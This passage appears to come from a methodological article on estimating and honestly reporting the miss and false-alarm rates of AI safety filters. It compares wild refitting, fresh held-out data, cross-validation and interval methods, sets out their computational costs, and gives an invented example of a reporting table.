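- Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, refit on small subsamples, perhaps 1,000 examples out of a million, and give the first such bound for new inputs. They assume squared error, a model class that contains the true relationship, and noise independent of the input. A 0/1 label meets the last condition only if every prompt is equally likely to be labelled harmful, and then a filter has nothing to learn.

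None of these papers bounds a miss rate. A standard inequality turns excess squared error into a limit on extra wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but the limit is loose. If the excess squared error is 0.01, the filter's error rate could be up to 2√0.01 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, higher than that of the best possible rule. For now, wild refitting is more useful for comparing settings than for publishing an error rate.

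### Fresh held-out data

Scoring the finished filter on new labelled items measures the error of that exact filter, without refitting or a model of the noise. This works only if nobody has used the items to fit the filter, choose λ or set the threshold, and if the items come from the population the report is about.

The remaining problem is chance variation. If the filter misses 10 of 200 harmful items, the miss rate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 1.5 percentage points and a 95% Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%.

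Ten misses in 200 is also the training result in the invented example with 10,000 items, where the covariance penalty raised the estimated miss rate from 5% to 9%. The optimism there was 4 points and the margin of error on fresh data is about 3 points, so fresh data is worth having even with only 200 harmful items. A sample that small could not reliably detect an optimism of 1 point. To reduce the margin to 1 point at a miss rate of 5%, the developer would need about 1,800 harmful items, which means a random sample of about 90,000 prompts if 2% of prompts are harmful. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because 9,800 harmless items give a margin of only 0.2 points at a rate of 1%.

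Correcting the training error doesn't remove this margin. The corrected 9% is still estimated from 200 harmful training items, and another 200 might have been easier or harder. The correction removes a bias, but only using more harmful items reduces the effect of chance.

Related items widen the interval further. Suppose the 200 harmful prompts come from 20 templates, and the filter catches either all ten prompts from a template or none. The result then amounts to one miss in 20, and the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

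When data are scarce, holding some out makes the filter worse. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, with 100 examples, the true error was 28.7%. Fitting to 80 examples and testing on 20 gave an average estimate of 33.3%, compared with 30.4% for cross-validation, and the interval was more than twice as wide. Hu and Simchi-Levi argue that large AI models need too much data to spare any for testing. This argument is weak when applied to guardrails. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training corpus, for example, has 736,803 texts, so holding out 2,000 would remove only 0.3% of the data. Carefully checked harmful examples are scarcer, but a developer who can't set aside a few hundred has no way to measure a miss rate precisely.

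### What the methods cost

For a linear probe on stored activations, any of these methods is affordable. The table assumes a guard that takes one hour to fit.

| Method | Error it estimates | Extra fits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh held-out data | new-input, actual filter | 0 | none |
| Wild refitting | same-input, actual filter (upper bound) | 1 or 2 per noise scale | hours |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | new-input, average filter | 10 | 10 hours |
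| Harrell's correction, 200 samples | new-input, unless the filter memorises | 200 | 8 days |
| Cross-validation with λ chosen inside | new-input, average tuned filter | 2,010 | 12 weeks |
| Bates and colleagues' intervals, 200 splits | new-input, actual filter (interval) | 11,000 | 15 months |
| Takano and colleagues' exact intervals | new-input, actual filter (interval) | 102,000 | 12 years |

The fits can run in parallel, so the times measure total computation. For a large fine-tuned guard, the realistic choices are fresh data and ten-fold cross-validation with grouped folds. Fresh data is better for a published rate because the rate is then measured on the filter that people will use.

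### What an honest report states

A reader can interpret an error rate only if the developer explains where it came from. Here is an invented example for a filter with a fixed threshold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | English prompts from adult users in November, each labelled by one annotator from the company's pool |
| Overlap | 8 of 208 harmful and 142 of 9,942 harmless prompts matched training data, exactly or by shared word sequences; removed before scoring |
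| Training error | miss rate 5.0%, false-alarm rate 1.0% |
| Corrected error | miss rate 10.0% (20 of 200), false-alarm rate 1.2% (118 of 9,800) |
| Method | one random sample of prompts collected after training ended |
| Tuning history | 20 values of λ and six checkpoints compared on separate validation data; test sample scored once |
| 95% intervals | miss rate 6.6–14.9%, false-alarm rate 1.0–1.4%, for this filter |

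The target population comes first because the other entries depend on it. It should cover the annotators as well as the prompts, since stricter annotators would produce different error rates for the same filter.

The developer should report the overlap separately for harmful and harmless items and state the matching method, because a search for exact copies can miss half of the overlap or more. Removing matches also changes the population slightly. If users do repeat prompts from the training set, the 10% applies only to prompts that are new to the filter, so the developer should also give the rate with the matches included.

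Publishing the training error next to the corrected one shows how much the filter has fitted its own labels. Here the miss rate rose from 5% to 10%, so a reader who saw only the training error would expect half as many misses. Some of the rise may come from harder prompts in November rather than from optimism.

The tuning history should count the versions the developer rejected. If the team had picked the best of 26 versions on the test sample, the interval would no longer be valid, and that row might be the only part of the table that differed. A developer who used cross-validation or the bootstrap should also say whether the interval describes the released filter or the average filter the method produces.
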